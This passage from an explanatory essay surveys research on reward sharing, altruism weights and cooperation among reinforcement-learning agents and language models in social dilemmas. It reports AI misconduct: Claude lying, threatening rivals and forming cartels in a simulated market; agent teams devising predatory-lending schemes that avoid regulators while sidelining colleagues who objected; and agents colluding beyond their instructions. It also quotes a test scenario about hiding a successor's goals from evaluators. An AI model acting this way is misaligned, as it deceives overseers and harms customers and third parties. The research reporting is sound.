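Another of their experiments bears on that question. Learning agents discount later rewards, and the experimenters varied how steeply. Agents that gave more weight to the future fired more, probably because an attack pays off only later, when the attacker can collect apples undisturbed. How much an agent values a later apple against an earlier one is part of its utility function. So even in Gathering, a change in what the agents valued changed how much they defected in the same world. (It was greater patience that made them more aggressive.)

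Agents with larger neural networks also attacked more in Gathering, where aiming at a moving rival is harder to learn than picking apples. In a second game, Wolfpack, two wolves earn more by catching their prey together. Agents with larger networks cooperated more in this game because coordinating a hunt is harder to learn than hunting alone. Network size affects what an agent manages to learn but not its incentives, so learned behaviour is an imperfect guide to those incentives.

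### Sharing the reward

The opposite experiment keeps the environment fixed and changes the rewards. Willis, Du and colleagues (2025) did this in *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas*, using a game called Commons Harvest. Seven agents pick apples from six patches and get a reward of 1 per apple. An apple grows back with a probability that depends on how many others remain in its patch. If an agent takes the last apple in a patch, none grow back there for the rest of the episode.

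The experimenters first trained selfish agents, starting with one and adding others one at a time. A single agent did best. Groups of two to four still sustained the patches, but with five or more the total harvest collapsed because the agents stripped every patch early and had nothing left to pick. An agent that takes the last apple in a patch gets the whole apple but bears only a share of the loss, and that share shrinks as the group grows.

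They then introduced reward exchange. Each agent keeps a share s of its own reward and divides the rest equally among the other n − 1 agents, so that agent i learns from

s·Rᵢ + (1 − s)/(n − 1) · Σ Rⱼ,

where the sum runs over the others. Dividing by s turns this into the agent's own reward plus w times each other agent's reward, with

w = (1 − s) / [(n − 1)s].

With two agents, w is (1 − s)/s, so the w of 1/3 that Ana needed in the café corresponds to keeping three quarters of her reward. With seven agents, the share each agent gives away is split six ways, so a w of 1/3 means keeping only a third. At s = 1/n, w is 1 and every agent learns from the group's total reward.

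The self-interest level of a game, written s*, is the largest share of their own rewards that agents can keep while each still does better with a cooperative policy than with a defecting one, whatever the others do. This definition requires policies to be already classified as cooperative or defecting, but Willis and colleagues estimate the level without classifying them. They take the selfish agents, lower s in steps, retrain the agents at each step, and look for the largest s at which the group's total reward is not significantly below the best they measured. They start with selfish agents to make the test deliberately hard. If even these agents stop overharvesting, defection is probably no longer an equilibrium.

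These totals are averages over five training runs, for values of s around the change. In the second game, Clean Up, seven agents again pick apples, but apples grow only if somebody keeps a river clean, and cleaning earns no reward.

| Share kept, s | w | Commons Harvest | Clean Up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.33 | 0.33 | 295 | 3,646 |
| 0.29 | 0.4 | 540 | 4,173 |
| 0.25 | 0.5 | 510 | 4,613 |
| 0.22 | 0.6 | 524 | 4,289 |

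Willis and colleagues estimate that s* is between 0.29 and 0.33 for Commons Harvest and between 0.25 and 0.29 for Clean Up. The required w, the value an agent places on another's apple relative to its own, is therefore at most 0.4 in the first game and 0.5 in the second. The change in Commons Harvest is abrupt, much like the jump at a threshold in the matrix games. The estimates are rough because they rest on five runs and widely spaced values of s.

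The experimenters used fixed policies only afterwards, to check that the games were dilemmas. For Commons Harvest, the defectors used policies from selfish training, which usually pick the last apple in a patch, and the cooperators used more restrained policies from training at s*. The experimenters played every mixture, from seven defectors to seven cooperators, for 225 episodes each. The group's total rose with every added cooperator, but an agent always collected more by defecting, however many others cooperated, so in material payoffs the game is a seven-player prisoner's dilemma.

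The starting point matters, however. Agents that had learned the game alone, and so had no habit of racing each other for apples, also learned to cooperate when they kept slightly more than s*, though they took longer. As in the stag hunt, there seems to be a range of w in which cooperation can last once it exists but selfish agents may not learn to cooperate.

In recordings of Clean Up from before the exchange, three agents cleaned the river at the start of an episode, left to pick apples as soon as any appeared, and came back only when the apples ran out. After the exchange, one of the three cleaned full-time. It picked no apples and relied on its share of everyone else's.

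A third game, Externality Mushrooms, was not a dilemma, because even a selfish agent does better by eating the mushrooms that benefit everyone. A red mushroom gives 1 to the agent that eats it, while a green one gives 2, divided among all five agents. Eating a mushroom makes more of its colour grow, so an agent that eats green ones gains later when the others eat the new ones. Agents placed directly in the five-player game never learned this, because the benefit arrives so many steps later, and they ate almost nothing but red. Anyone watching would have concluded that the game rewarded selfishness, but the agents were failing to maximise their own rewards. Sharing rewards didn't help, because there was no conflict of interest to remove.

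### When everyone learns from the total

If a w of 0.4 or 0.5 is enough, a w of 1 might seem safer still. Guo, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *SocialJax*, tested this in a suite of nine simulated dilemmas. They trained agents on their own rewards, on the common total, and on three mixtures in between. The ratio they report for each mixture is the same quantity as w. This table gives the group's average return in six of the games and the smallest w that came within 5 per cent of the best result:

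| Game | w = 0 | w = 0.25 | w = 0.5 | w = 0.75 | w = 1 | Smallest sufficient w |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coop Mining | 446 | 727 | 741 | 729 | 726 | 0.25 |
| Coins | 39 | 93 | 162 | 163 | 164 | 0.5 |
| Clean Up | 0 | 1,260 | 1,780 | 1,310 | 970 | 0.5 |
| Harvest: Closed | 71 | 191 | 311 | 323 | 338 | 0.75 |
| Harvest: Open | 67 | 70 | 283 | 393 | 420 | 1 |
| Gift Refinement | 105 | 184 | 299 | 342 | 505 | 1 |

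Some concern for others helped in every game, but in Clean Up full concern did little more than half as well as a w of 0.5. Results in Clean Up varied a good deal between runs, but this gap is larger than the standard deviation of 340 around the best figure.

Guo and colleagues offer two explanations, which they did not test directly. The first is the credit assignment problem. When several agents all learn from one total reward, most of what each receives comes from the others' actions, so an agent can't easily tell which of its own actions helped. The second is the lazy agent problem, a form of free riding in which an agent collects the full common reward while the others do the work, and so may never learn to do any itself. Willis and colleagues suspected the same two causes when their agents did best at s* and slightly worse with a team reward.

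Under a common reward, an idle agent that could have cleaned the river loses as much as everyone else, so by Turner's definition it isn't defecting. A free rider in a public-goods game gains by contributing nothing, but this agent has no incentive to be idle and hasn't learned to be useful. Giving the agents identical goals removed the conflict between them but made it harder for them to learn their parts.

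A common goal is also not enough for agents to learn to coordinate. In Willis and colleagues' Commons Harvest, seven agents with a team reward collected fewer apples in total than one agent did alone. All seven would have gained if six had stayed out of the way while the seventh picked.

The thresholds of the matrix games predict some of the SocialJax results. In Coins, an agent that takes a coin of the other agent's colour gains 1, and the other agent loses 2, or 3 if it would have picked up the coin itself. Agents should therefore stop taking each other's coins somewhere between w = 1/3 and w = 1/2, and the returns rise from 93 at w = 0.25 to nearly their maximum at w = 0.5. The same arithmetic fails in Gift Refinement. An agent can exchange a token for a reward of 1 or give it away, in which case the receiver gets three tokens, so a w just above 1/3 should be enough to make giving worthwhile.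 Yet the agents earned only 299 at w = 0.5, compared with 505 under a common reward. Guo and colleagues infer that the temptation to free-ride is especially strong in this game, but the arithmetic suggests that it should be gone by w = 0.5 and that the agents had trouble learning to give.

The two Harvest games differ in their maps. In Harvest: Closed, the apples grow in two separate rooms with one entrance each. Harvest: Open has no inner walls, and a single greedy agent can ruin the returns of all the others. A w of 0.75 was enough to keep the apples growing in the closed map, but the agents needed a common reward in the open one. So the map affects how much concern for others the agents need.

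### Agents that pay each other

In the experiments so far, the experimenters fixed how much reward each agent passed on. In *Learning to Incentivize Other Learning Agents*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2020) let the agents learn how much to give. Each agent has a second function that sends rewards to the others, and it adjusts this function only to increase its own reward by changing how the others behave. In their simplest game, one agent can leave through a door and gain 10, but only if another agent pulls a lever and loses 1. Agents trained on their own rewards without this function never get out. Agents with it learn to reward whoever pulls the lever, and in Clean Up they reach a nearly ideal division of labour.

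Altmann, Phan and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Incentivized Cooperation under Changing Rewards*, propose a simpler exchange called DRIVE. An agent that has just done at least as well as it expected announces its reward to its neighbours. A neighbour replies with its own average reward minus the announced reward. The announcer adds this difference to its reward, and the neighbour subtracts it from its own.

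Suppose Ana and Ben use this exchange in the café, and Ana has been pocketing her tips every night while Ben shares his. She announces £70. Ben's average is £30, so he replies −40. Ana ends up with a reward of 30 and Ben with 70. The exchange swaps T and S and leaves R and P unchanged. If Ben shares, Ana now gets 60 by sharing and 30 by pocketing. If he pockets, she gets 70 by sharing and 40 by pocketing. Sharing is therefore dominant for both, and the same holds for any payoffs with T > R > P > S.

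Altmann and colleagues prove this for two agents, and prove that it still holds when everyone's rewards are multiplied by the same positive number or shifted by the same amount. The second result helps distinguish concern that grows with the stakes from a fixed dislike of defecting. In MATE, an older method, agents exchange tokens of a fixed value x, which must be at least P − S and at least (T − R)/3. If the rewards grow tenfold, the token has to grow tenfold too, or the incentive to defect returns. DRIVE's payments are differences between rewards, so they grow with the stakes automatically. When the size of the rewards changed during training, cooperation among MATE agents fell in most of the games, while DRIVE agents kept cooperating apart from brief dips when the rewards shrank almost to nothing.

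The proof concerns incentives and, as Altmann and colleagues stress, does not guarantee that learning agents will cooperate. It also assumes that the defection has been going on for a while. If Ben has been sharing with a sharer, his average is about £60. The first time Ana pockets her tips, he replies −10 and she is left with £60, the same as if she had shared.

A more serious condition is that agents must follow the protocol truthfully. If Ana doesn't announce her £70, Ben has nothing to reply to and she keeps the money. Altmann and colleagues argue that silence gives no stable advantage because the silent agent gives up the benefits of the exchange. But announcing a reward benefits an agent only when its neighbour's average is higher than that reward, so a selfish agent free to choose would report its bad nights and hide its good ones. In their own list of cases for the two-player game,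 a silent defector keeps T without a penalty. The exchange therefore removes the incentive to defect only if something else keeps agents from gaining by hiding their rewards.

Removing the incentive to defect can also reduce the group's total payoff. Altmann and colleagues estimated the payoffs in a two-agent version of Harvest at about R = 0.3, P = 0.06, T = 0.9 and S = −0.01. These payoffs are ordered as in a prisoner's dilemma, but a lone defector raises the total from 0.6 to 0.89, so its choice isn't a defection by Turner's definition. An agent that valued the other's apples as much as its own would still make that choice, since the threshold for w against a cooperator is almost 2. DRIVE gives both agents a reason to cooperate, and if they do, they collect fewer apples in total than if one of them had defected.

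### Two ways to change the same incentive

A simple calculation shows how the world and the reward function combine. Suppose an agent has reached the last apple in a patch. If it takes the apple, it gets 1 and the patch dies. If it leaves the apple, the patch will yield F more apples, which n agents share equally. As long as nobody else takes the last apple, the agent does better to leave it when

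(F/n) · [1 + (n − 1)w] > 1.

With F = 4, a selfish agent leaves the apple in a group of three and takes it in a group of seven. In the larger group, the agent would leave the apple if w were raised above 0.125. Even a selfish agent would leave it if the patch regrew fast enough to put F above 7. F and n describe the environment and w describes the agent. A change in any of them can reverse the inequality, so the calculation gives no reason to attribute the incentive to only one of them.

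If another agent is certain to take the apple anyway, F no longer affects the choice. Taking the apple is then worth 1 and leaving it is worth w, so only an agent that cares more about others than itself would leave it. This may be part of why selfish habits are so hard to break in these games, and why agents in Harvest: Open did best with a common reward.

Reward exchange can change either the world or the agent. Willis and colleagues describe it as a contract and suggest that fishing nations could agree to exchange a proportion of their profits. Such a contract would move real money, so it would change the material payoffs. A developer who writes the same formula into an agent's reward function changes only what the agent learns to pursue, without moving any money or apples. The learning algorithm receives the same numbers in both cases.

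These experiments leave out the hard part of training an AI system to have different values, which is getting the system to adopt them. The designer writes w into the reward function, and the algorithm then optimises exactly that formula. Nobody can write a weight of 0.5 into a language model like this. Its developers can choose what to reward, but they have to find out from its behaviour what it has come to value, which is why experiments with language models in similar games are useful. Even in the simulations, agents sometimes failed to learn the behaviour their rewards favoured, as happened with the mushroom eaters. Willis and colleagues also trained and tested their agents in the same game, so the results don't show whether concern for others learned while harvesting apples would carry over to other situations.

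The simulated worlds are also unusually easy on generous agents. Every agent in a group gets the same w, so the generous ones meet a selfish newcomer only if the experimenters add one as a test. Agents also lose nothing by going without apples. The full-time cleaner in Clean Up does well on its share of the others' rewards, but it would be the first to drop out if agents needed apples of their own to stay in the game.

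## Language models trained to cooperate

Developers train a language model in stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next word in a very large body of text, much of it from the internet. Post-training turns the model into an assistant, usually by training it to imitate good answers and then to favour the answers that people or other models prefer. Developers also use reinforcement learning, the method used to train the apple pickers, to reward the model for solving problems in fields such as mathematics and coding.

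All of this changes how a model behaves, but the reply to the bold claim requires training to change how the model ranks outcomes. The change must be large enough to pass the thresholds of the games the model will play, and it must last when a game looks different from the ones in training.

### Documents about well-behaved AI

The internet contains a lot of text about AI, from stories about murderous robots to technical papers on how AI systems might deceive their makers. A model could learn from this text how an AI is expected to act. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) tested this idea by pretraining models from scratch and varying only the training text about AI. Each model had 6.9 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), which is small by current standards. For some models, the researchers added invented documents in which AI systems face high-stakes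 choices and behave well or badly, making up about 1 per cent of the training text.

The researchers then gave each model 4,174 questions. Each question describes a situation and offers two actions, one aligned and one misaligned. In one of them, an AI is designing its successor and can make it faithful either to the developers' goals or to its own, while hiding the second choice from evaluators. The invented documents covered situations like those in about two thirds of the questions, and the researchers held the rest back to see whether the effect would spread. These are the shares of misaligned answers before any post-training:

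| What the model read about AI | Questions covered by the documents | Questions held back |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Web text with most AI content removed | 31% | 22% |
| Web text plus documents about misbehaving AI | 51% | 40% |
| Web text plus documents about well-behaved AI | 9% | 6% |

Adding good examples helped much more than removing bad ones, and it helped just as much on the held-back questions. The difference persisted after all the models went through the same post-training. With an added instruction to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model whose training text included examples of well-behaved AI gave misaligned answers 9 per cent of the time, against 34 per cent for the model trained on ordinary text. The drawback was a drop of 2 to 4 percentage points in average performance on seven tests of general ability.

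The fall from 45 to 9 per cent is limited evidence of a change in the model's values. A model that answered at random would score 50 per cent, and so would one that always picked the first answer, because the researchers showed each question in both orders. The 45 per cent may therefore reflect weak leanings as much as bad values. The model also gives up no computing power or influence by choosing the faithful successor. The questions measure which action the model predicts an AI assistant would take, and the answers could be the same whether its w is 0.1 or 1, so they don't show what the model would do if it gained from defecting.

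The AI Futures Project, which publishes scenarios of how AI might develop, argues in *We aren't worried about misalignment as self-fulfilling prophecy* that pretraining has only a minority influence on a model's alignment and that later training matters more. It was answering critics who feared that stories about rogue AI would help to create it. The group points out that Claude, Anthropic's model, mostly behaves like the honest assistant it was trained to be rather than like the rogue AI of fiction. Claude also seems to share Anthropic's interest in animal welfare, which most writers on the internet do not. The group also cites an Anthropic experiment in which a model read fake documents saying that Claude constantly cheats on its tasks. The model did cheat more, but simple post-training aimed at its behaviour removed most of the effect.

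The 25-point gap that survived post-training in Tice and colleagues' models is weaker evidence against this view than it first appears, because the documents targeted what the test measured and the post-training did not. The safety examples in post-training dealt mostly with misuse, such as requests for dangerous information, and hardly at all with AI systems that deceive or seek power. Tice and colleagues also used no reinforcement learning on difficult tasks, the kind of training that the AI Futures Project expects to matter most.

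Some of the results even fit the AI Futures Project's view. The documents worked nearly as well when the models read them only in the last 1 per cent of pretraining, which suggests that recent training counts for more than early training. And the model that had read about misbehaving AI throughout pretraining ended up better behaved after post-training than the model trained on ordinary text. (Similar documents added late did leave a lasting increase in misaligned answers.)

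The reply doesn't depend on who is right, since every phase in dispute is a phase of training. But the AI Futures Project expects that long practice at hard problems will teach models to care about succeeding and gaining power, even when the problems are only mathematics and code. If so, the last phase of training could lower w after earlier phases had raised it.

### Rewards for moral play

In a game, a trainer can specify exactly what a model should value. In 2024, Tennant and colleagues took an already trained language model and fine-tuned it with reinforcement learning on the repeated prisoner's dilemma. They wrote the rewards themselves, drawing on two moral theories. Utilitarianism judges an action by its consequences, so a utilitarian reward might be the sum of the two players' payoffs, which is the same as setting w to 1. Deontological ethics judges the act itself, so a deontological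 reward might subtract a fixed penalty, corresponding to the fixed dislike m, for defecting on a partner who has just cooperated.

The trained model also applied its moral framework to similar games. *MoralReason* (2025) objects that this proves little, because the test games resembled the training game and the training was long. The objection seems right, because a model that has learned to pick the cooperative move in small payoff tables will pick it in other small tables, whether or not its utility depends on the other player's payoff.

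Another method trains a model on the choices that an agent with known values would make. *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* (2025) did this with OpenAI's GPT-4o. Its dataset contained two sets of answers to a prisoner's dilemma in which the players move in turn. One set was optimal for a purely selfish player, and the other for a morally motivated player, who gives weight to what would happen if everybody acted as it does. Both players had the same beliefs about their partner, so any difference between the sets came from the utility function. This is about as close as anyone has come to writing a utility function into a language model, but the training data contain only the answers, and many other functions, or a list of memorised moves, would produce the same ones.

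There is better evidence that a function can take hold, though for attitudes to risk and not for concern for others. When a model has to state its choice in a single word, it picks option i with probability

exp(uᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(uⱼ),

where uᵢ is the score that the network gives to option i. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) points out that economists have used this same rule since the 1970s to describe people whose choices are partly random, so the scores can stand in for utilities. The researchers trained an open model towards two chosen levels of risk aversion and then estimated its risk aversion from choices it had never seen in training. They recovered both levels with high precision. If the same could be done for w, an engineer could aim for 0.7 and check the result on new games.

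Training on games sometimes improves a model's conduct outside them. *Pedagogical Games* fine-tuned a model with moral rewards on purely numerical games that contained no moral language. The model then took up to 35 per cent fewer harmful actions in unrelated interactive settings, but only when the training used repeated public-goods games and its difficulty suited the model's ability. Training on two-player games of give and take did not transfer, possibly because returning favours in a repeated two-player game benefits even a selfish player, so a model can learn to do it without learning to care about anyone.

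Training can also make a model behave worse in an environment that has not changed. *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* (Anderson, 2026) describes how Anthropic trained Claude to resist hostile agents and to do well in business. Claude then began to lie, threaten rivals and form illegal cartels in Vending Bench Arena, a simulated market where models compete to make money. The behaviour disappeared when Anthropic removed this training from a later model, Opus 4.8. Claude had the opportunity to form cartels with or without the training, so whether it did so depended on the training. The episode alone doesn't show whether the training changed Claude's values or only taught it some tactics.

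### Models that free-ride

Most models have had no training in social dilemmas. In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) had such models play a 15-round public-goods game with seven players. In each round, a player had 20 tokens and chose how many to put in a common pool. The experimenters multiplied the pool by 1.6 and divided it equally. Players could also choose between a group whose members could reward or punish each other afterwards and one whose members could not.

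If all seven are in the same group, a token put in the pool returns 1.6/7, or about 0.23, to each of them. The giver loses about 0.77 and the other six gain about 1.37 in total, so a player with no prospect of reward or punishment needs a w above about 0.56 to give.

The experimenters compared ordinary chat models with reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. The ordinary models almost never free-rode, which Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues define as giving a quarter of their tokens or less. Llama-3.3-70B gave an average of 18.7 of its 20 tokens, slightly more than the human players in an earlier experiment. The reasoning model o1-mini gave an average of 5.4 and free-rode in 69 per cent of cases. Groups of o1-mini also earned less, about 40 tokens per player per round compared with about 47 for Llama.

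The models' explanations for their choices suggest that these results reflect differences in ability, rather than reasoning making models selfish. o1-mini wrote that "contributing 0 tokens allows me to maximize my own payoff". Llama, which gave everything, wrote that its aim was to "maximize the project's earnings and, by extension, my own payoff". That reasoning is wrong by itself, since each token contributed lowers the contributor's payoff by 0.77, although Llama also cited possible rewards from other players. If we take both explanations at face value, both models were trying to maximize their own payoff, and o1-mini was better at working out how. In the simulated commons, too, agents sometimes behaved well or badly because of what they had managed to learn rather than because of their rewards.

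A model's explanation is weak evidence of why it acted, but when the experimenters sorted thousands of explanations, groups that grew more cooperative appealed to the common good far more often than groups whose cooperation broke down. The pattern across all the models is less simple. One version of o3-mini, also a reasoning model, never free-rode and gave about half its tokens whatever happened, and two of the other results for reasoning models come from a single run each.

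In a newer and larger comparison, a model's developer was a better predictor of cooperation than its size, generation or reasoning ability. Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, had 25 models from seven developers play 38 games against each other and against fixed strategies. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, cooperation ranged from 1.5 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-5 Nano to 71.5 per cent for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. People cooperate about 37 per cent of the time when they play the game once. In games of pure competition or coordination, the models played similarly.

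Since all the models faced the same payoffs and the same text, the differences must lie in the models. Affonso attributes them to training, which is likely, but comparing finished models can't establish it. The developers don't seem to be deliberately controlling how much their models cooperate. Cooperation fell from 50 per cent to 1.5 per cent over successive releases of OpenAI's small models, while it rose from 8 to 57 per cent among Google's. A company that replaced a model with its successor could get one that cooperates much more or much less.

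Liu, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Coopshift*, come closer to isolating the effect of training. They took seven families of small open models and compared three versions of each, one straight from pretraining, one after learning to imitate good answers, and one after further training on preferences or rewards. Copies of the same version played each other for 200 rounds in seven kinds of dilemma. In one game, three players each decide whether to pay a cost so that the other two gain. The table shows how often they paid, with the w at which a player who thought only about the current round would start to pay:

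| Gain to the others per unit of cost | w needed | After pretraining | After imitation | After preferences or rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.4 | 0.42 | 54% | 16% | 12% |
| 2.0 | 0.50 | 53% | 13% | 9% |
| 1.4 | 0.71 | 54% | 14% | 9% |
| 1.1 | 0.91 | 54% | 13% | 9% |

The pretrained models paid slightly more than half the time, whether paying did a lot of good or hardly any. This is close to chance and gives no sign of concern for anyone. The post-trained models paid much less often and responded slightly more to the payoffs. Their response was clearer in a public-goods game, where the contributions of models from the last stage of training fell from 42 to 31 per cent when the return to each player from a contributed unit was reduced from 0.8 to 0.4.

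The post-trained models also cooperated less when shown more earlier rounds. Increasing the number from two to forty reduced cooperation by about 8 points after imitation training and 11 points after the last training stage, compared with about 1 point for the pretrained models.

These results are discouraging for the hope that ordinary post-training would raise w as a side effect, but they don't show that it makes models selfish. The instructions gave the models a long-run payoff to pursue and a 99 per cent chance of another round. In the first row of the table, three players who always pay earn 1.4 units each per round, while three who never pay earn nothing, so even a selfish player with foresight has reason to try to keep cooperation going. Post-training had taught the models to follow instructions, so they may have been trying to pursue the payoff and doing it badly.

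### Values or habit

A cooperative record can come from concern for the partner, from a dislike of the act of defecting, or from a habit of choosing the move that looked right in training. To tell them apart, an experimenter can change the game and see whether the agent's choices change where its supposed utility function predicts. Take the first matrix from the two-player dilemmas, with T, R, P and S equal to 4, 3, 1 and 0, and a partner who is known to cooperate. An agent with w = 0.5 cooperates, and so does an agent with w = 0 and a fixed dislike of m = 2 for defecting on a cooperator. Most changes to the game separate them:

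| Change | Agent with w = 0.5 | Agent with m = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| All payoffs multiplied by ten | Cooperates | Defects |
| T raised from 4 to 4.8 | Defects | Cooperates |
| Partner known to defect | Cooperates | Defects |
| Partner's winnings go to nobody | Defects | Cooperates |
| Same payoffs in a different story | Cooperates | Cooperates |

An agent that cooperated out of habit would follow neither column. It would cooperate as long as the game resembled those it had trained on, but might do anything if the story changed, even with the same payoffs. Real models choose partly at random, so an experimenter should look for a change in how often they cooperate rather than a complete switch. The experimenter could estimate w from some of these games and use it to predict choices in the others, much as Andreoni and Miller used their students' gifts to predict play in a prisoner's dilemma.

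Han, Huynh and colleagues (2026) made the first change in a large experiment, reported in *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages*. Five commercial models each played a ten-round prisoner's dilemma against a copy of themselves. The penalties for T, R, P and S were 0, 2, 6 and 10, which the researchers multiplied by ten numbers from 0.01 to 1,000. The thresholds for w, 1/4 against a cooperator and 2/3 against a defector, again don't depend on the multiplier, so an agent with a fixed w should play the same way at every scale. An agent with a fixed dislike of defecting should instead defect more as the stakes grow.

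Neither description fits the results. Grok 4.20 mostly defected when the penalties were tiny and mostly cooperated when they were of ordinary size, with cooperation ranging from 27 to 91 per cent across the scales. GPT-5.4 Nano also cooperated more as the penalties grew, ranging from 44 to 68 per cent. Claude Haiku 4.5 changed least, staying between 37 and 45 per cent, with cooperation falling at intermediate fractions and then recovering. Only Qwen3 moved in the direction that a fixed dislike would produce, and only slightly.

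The experimenters also told each model that it was either cooperative or selfish. When no penalty was larger than 1, all five models cooperated more if told they were selfish, Qwen3 by 91 percentage points. At larger scales, Claude and Gemini followed the instruction, while Qwen3 and Grok still did the reverse. Because the game is framed as a police interrogation, some models may have taken "cooperative" to mean willing to confess, but that would not explain why the effect changes with scale. The effect of scale also varied with the language of the prompt and was largest in English for four of the five models.

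Most of the change came at payoffs below 1, so the cause may be trouble with decimals rather than unstable values. Even so, an agent whose cooperation depends on whether a penalty is given as 0.1 or 10 can't be relied on to cooperate when the stakes are high. Quoting a single w for such a model would be wrong.

In Affonso's games, by contrast, the models knew which round would be the last. A selfish player may cooperate in early rounds to encourage its partner to do the same, but it gains nothing by cooperating in the final round. The payoffs were 5, 3, 1 and 0, as in the second of the earlier matrices, so a player needs a w between 1/4 and 2/3 to cooperate at the end, depending on how likely it thinks its partner is to cooperate. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated more than half the time through round nine and never in round ten, as a selfish player with good foresight would. Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated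 57 per cent of the time in round ten, compared with about 10 to 20 per cent for people.

Claude's cooperation in the last round is the best evidence so far that a deployed language model cooperates for some reason other than its future payoff. Affonso suggests that cooperation may be a goal in itself for such models, but also that they may not be inclined to reason backwards from the end of the game, in which case cooperation could be a habit. Raising T in the final round alone would help to distinguish habit from concern for the partner. Cooperation should fall as T passes the threshold if the model is concerned for its partner, with no particular change expected there if it acts out of habit.

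A language model may not act on the preferences it states, even when they are consistent. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) asked seven recent models to choose between pairs of outcomes concerning religions, animals, countries and policies. A single ranking per model and subject predicted 94 per cent of the held-back choices. That is consistent enough to count as real preferences by the standard economists apply to people, but the paper also reports what its subtitle calls "A Utility-Behavior Gap". *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) offers a way to measure such gaps. It estimates a model's altruism both from simple questions about dividing money and from its play in games, using the same utility function so that the two estimates are on the same scale. If a model's w were 0.6 in the questions and 0.1 in the games,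 its answers would be a poor guide to its behaviour.

Another problem with all these experiments is that the points have no use to a language model outside the game, and it may not value them at all. An agent that doesn't care about its own points loses nothing it values by cooperating, so it would look generous however many points it gave up. To find out what a model does when defecting would benefit it, an experimenter needs stakes that matter to it, such as success at the task it was trained to complete. None of the experiments here has trained a model to cooperate and then tested it under the whole set of changes.

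### Teams of trained models

Developers increasingly use models in teams, and a model that behaves well alone may not do so in a team. In an Anthropic study, *AI Organizations Can Be More Effective but Less Aligned than Individual Agents*, Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave 12 business tasks to single models and to teams built from the same models. Ten were consulting jobs based on cases in which US regulators had punished real companies, and two were software projects. In each task, making more money conflicted with treating people well. Across all 12, the teams did better on the business goal and worse on ethics.

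The gap was wide when the task was to help a bank earn more from consumer loans. A single copy of Claude Opus 4.1 recognised that the most profitable plan was predatory lending and instead proposed a programme to improve customers' finances. On scales from 0 to 1, it scored 0.1 for business and 1.0 for ethics. A team of copies of the same model proposed finding customers in poor areas, keeping them in loans that refinanced automatically, and avoiding regulators' attention. The team scored 0.8 for business and 0.35 for ethics.

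Every agent on the team had the same training, so a difference in training can't explain the result. Shen and colleagues found that agents with a narrow job, such as financial projections, concentrated on it and stopped considering the problem as a whole. An agent weights the harm it expects to do by w, its concern for those it harms. If it sees only a spreadsheet, it expects no harm, so a high w makes no difference. Some agents did raise ethical objections, but others ignored their emails or left those agents out of later conversations.

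Better training may still help. Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic had tested specifically for safety as an agent, showed a much smaller gap on the consulting tasks. Models from other developers also showed smaller gaps, but partly because they scored lower on ethics to begin with. Whether the organisation was hierarchical or flat made little difference.

According to Anderson, groups of agents from leading developers also acted together in 2026 in ways that their instructions did not allow. Anderson reports that OpenAI partly blames its own incident on training agents to work under other agents' direction, which OpenAI says made them too ready to defer to one another. It is not publicly known how much training in good conduct those agents had received. If OpenAI's explanation is right, it reveals a gap in the idea of training models to cooperate. A single w describes concern for one other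 party, but an agent in a team has several to consider, including its fellow agents, its users and people outside who never appear in its instructions. Training can make an agent more willing to help its fellow agents without increasing its concern for anyone else.

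## Agents whose goals are almost the same

Agents that share one utility function can't defect on each other, but in some games even a tiny difference in goals makes agents lose nearly everything they both want. Small differences often do little harm. For example, two colleagues who both want a project to succeed, and differ only in that each would like a little more of the credit, usually get along.

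### A race to the bottom

Conitzer and Oesterheld describe two AI agents that together provide a service. Each agent chooses the quality of its part, a whole number from 0 to 7, and the quality of the service is the lower of the two numbers. An agent's utility is the quality of the service plus a bonus of 4 if its part is the worse one. If the parts are equally good, each agent gets a bonus of 2. The people who use the service aren't players in the game and care only about its quality.

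Both agents want a good service, and if both choose 7 they get 9 each. The table shows what happens at each tie if one agent lowers its quality by one step:

| Both choose | Each gets | An agent that drops one step gets | Its partner then gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 9 | 10 | 6 |
| 6 | 8 | 9 | 5 |
| 5 | 7 | 8 | 4 |
| 4 | 6 | 7 | 3 |
| 3 | 5 | 6 | 2 |
| 2 | 4 | 5 | 1 |
| 1 | 3 | 4 | 0 |
| 0 | 2 | (cannot drop) | |

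Dropping from 7 to 6 makes the service one unit worse but raises the agent's bonus from 2 to 4, so its utility rises from 9 to 10. Its partner's utility falls to 6, which the partner can raise to 8 by also dropping to 6, or to 9 by dropping to 5. The same incentive exists at every level until both agents reach 0 and can go no lower. An agent that then raised its quality alone would lose its bonus without improving the service. Both choosing 0 is therefore the only equilibrium, and it gives them a utility of 2 each.

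The agents could also reach 0 by reasoning, without playing any rounds. Choosing 7 is never best, whatever an agent believes about its partner. If the partner might choose 6 or 7, then 6 is better, and if the partner will choose a lower number, the agent does better by choosing that number. An agent that knows its partner reasons this way can rule out 6 next, then 5, and so on down to 0. Conitzer and Oesterheld add that typical learning algorithms, which use only the learner's own utility, would end up at 0 too.

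They call these agents almost perfectly aligned because in every outcome the two utilities are within 4 of each other and of the service's quality, though 4 is a large difference on a scale that stops at 7. The argument also works with a much smaller bonus. Undercutting a tie by one step gains an agent half the bonus and loses it one step of quality, so undercutting benefits the agent whenever half the bonus exceeds the step. If the agents can set quality in steps of 0.01, a bonus of 0.03 is enough. Their utilities then never differ by more than 0.03, and the only equilibrium still gives them 0.015 each when they could have had 7.015.

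Sourbut, Hammond and Wood (2024), in *Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games*, prove a general version of this result. They score how similar a group's goals are by comparing each agent's utility function with the group's total, after putting them on a common scale. In a family of games like this one, the score approaches perfect similarity as the number of levels grows. At the same time, the share of the possible welfare that the agents lose at the only equilibrium approaches 100 per cent.

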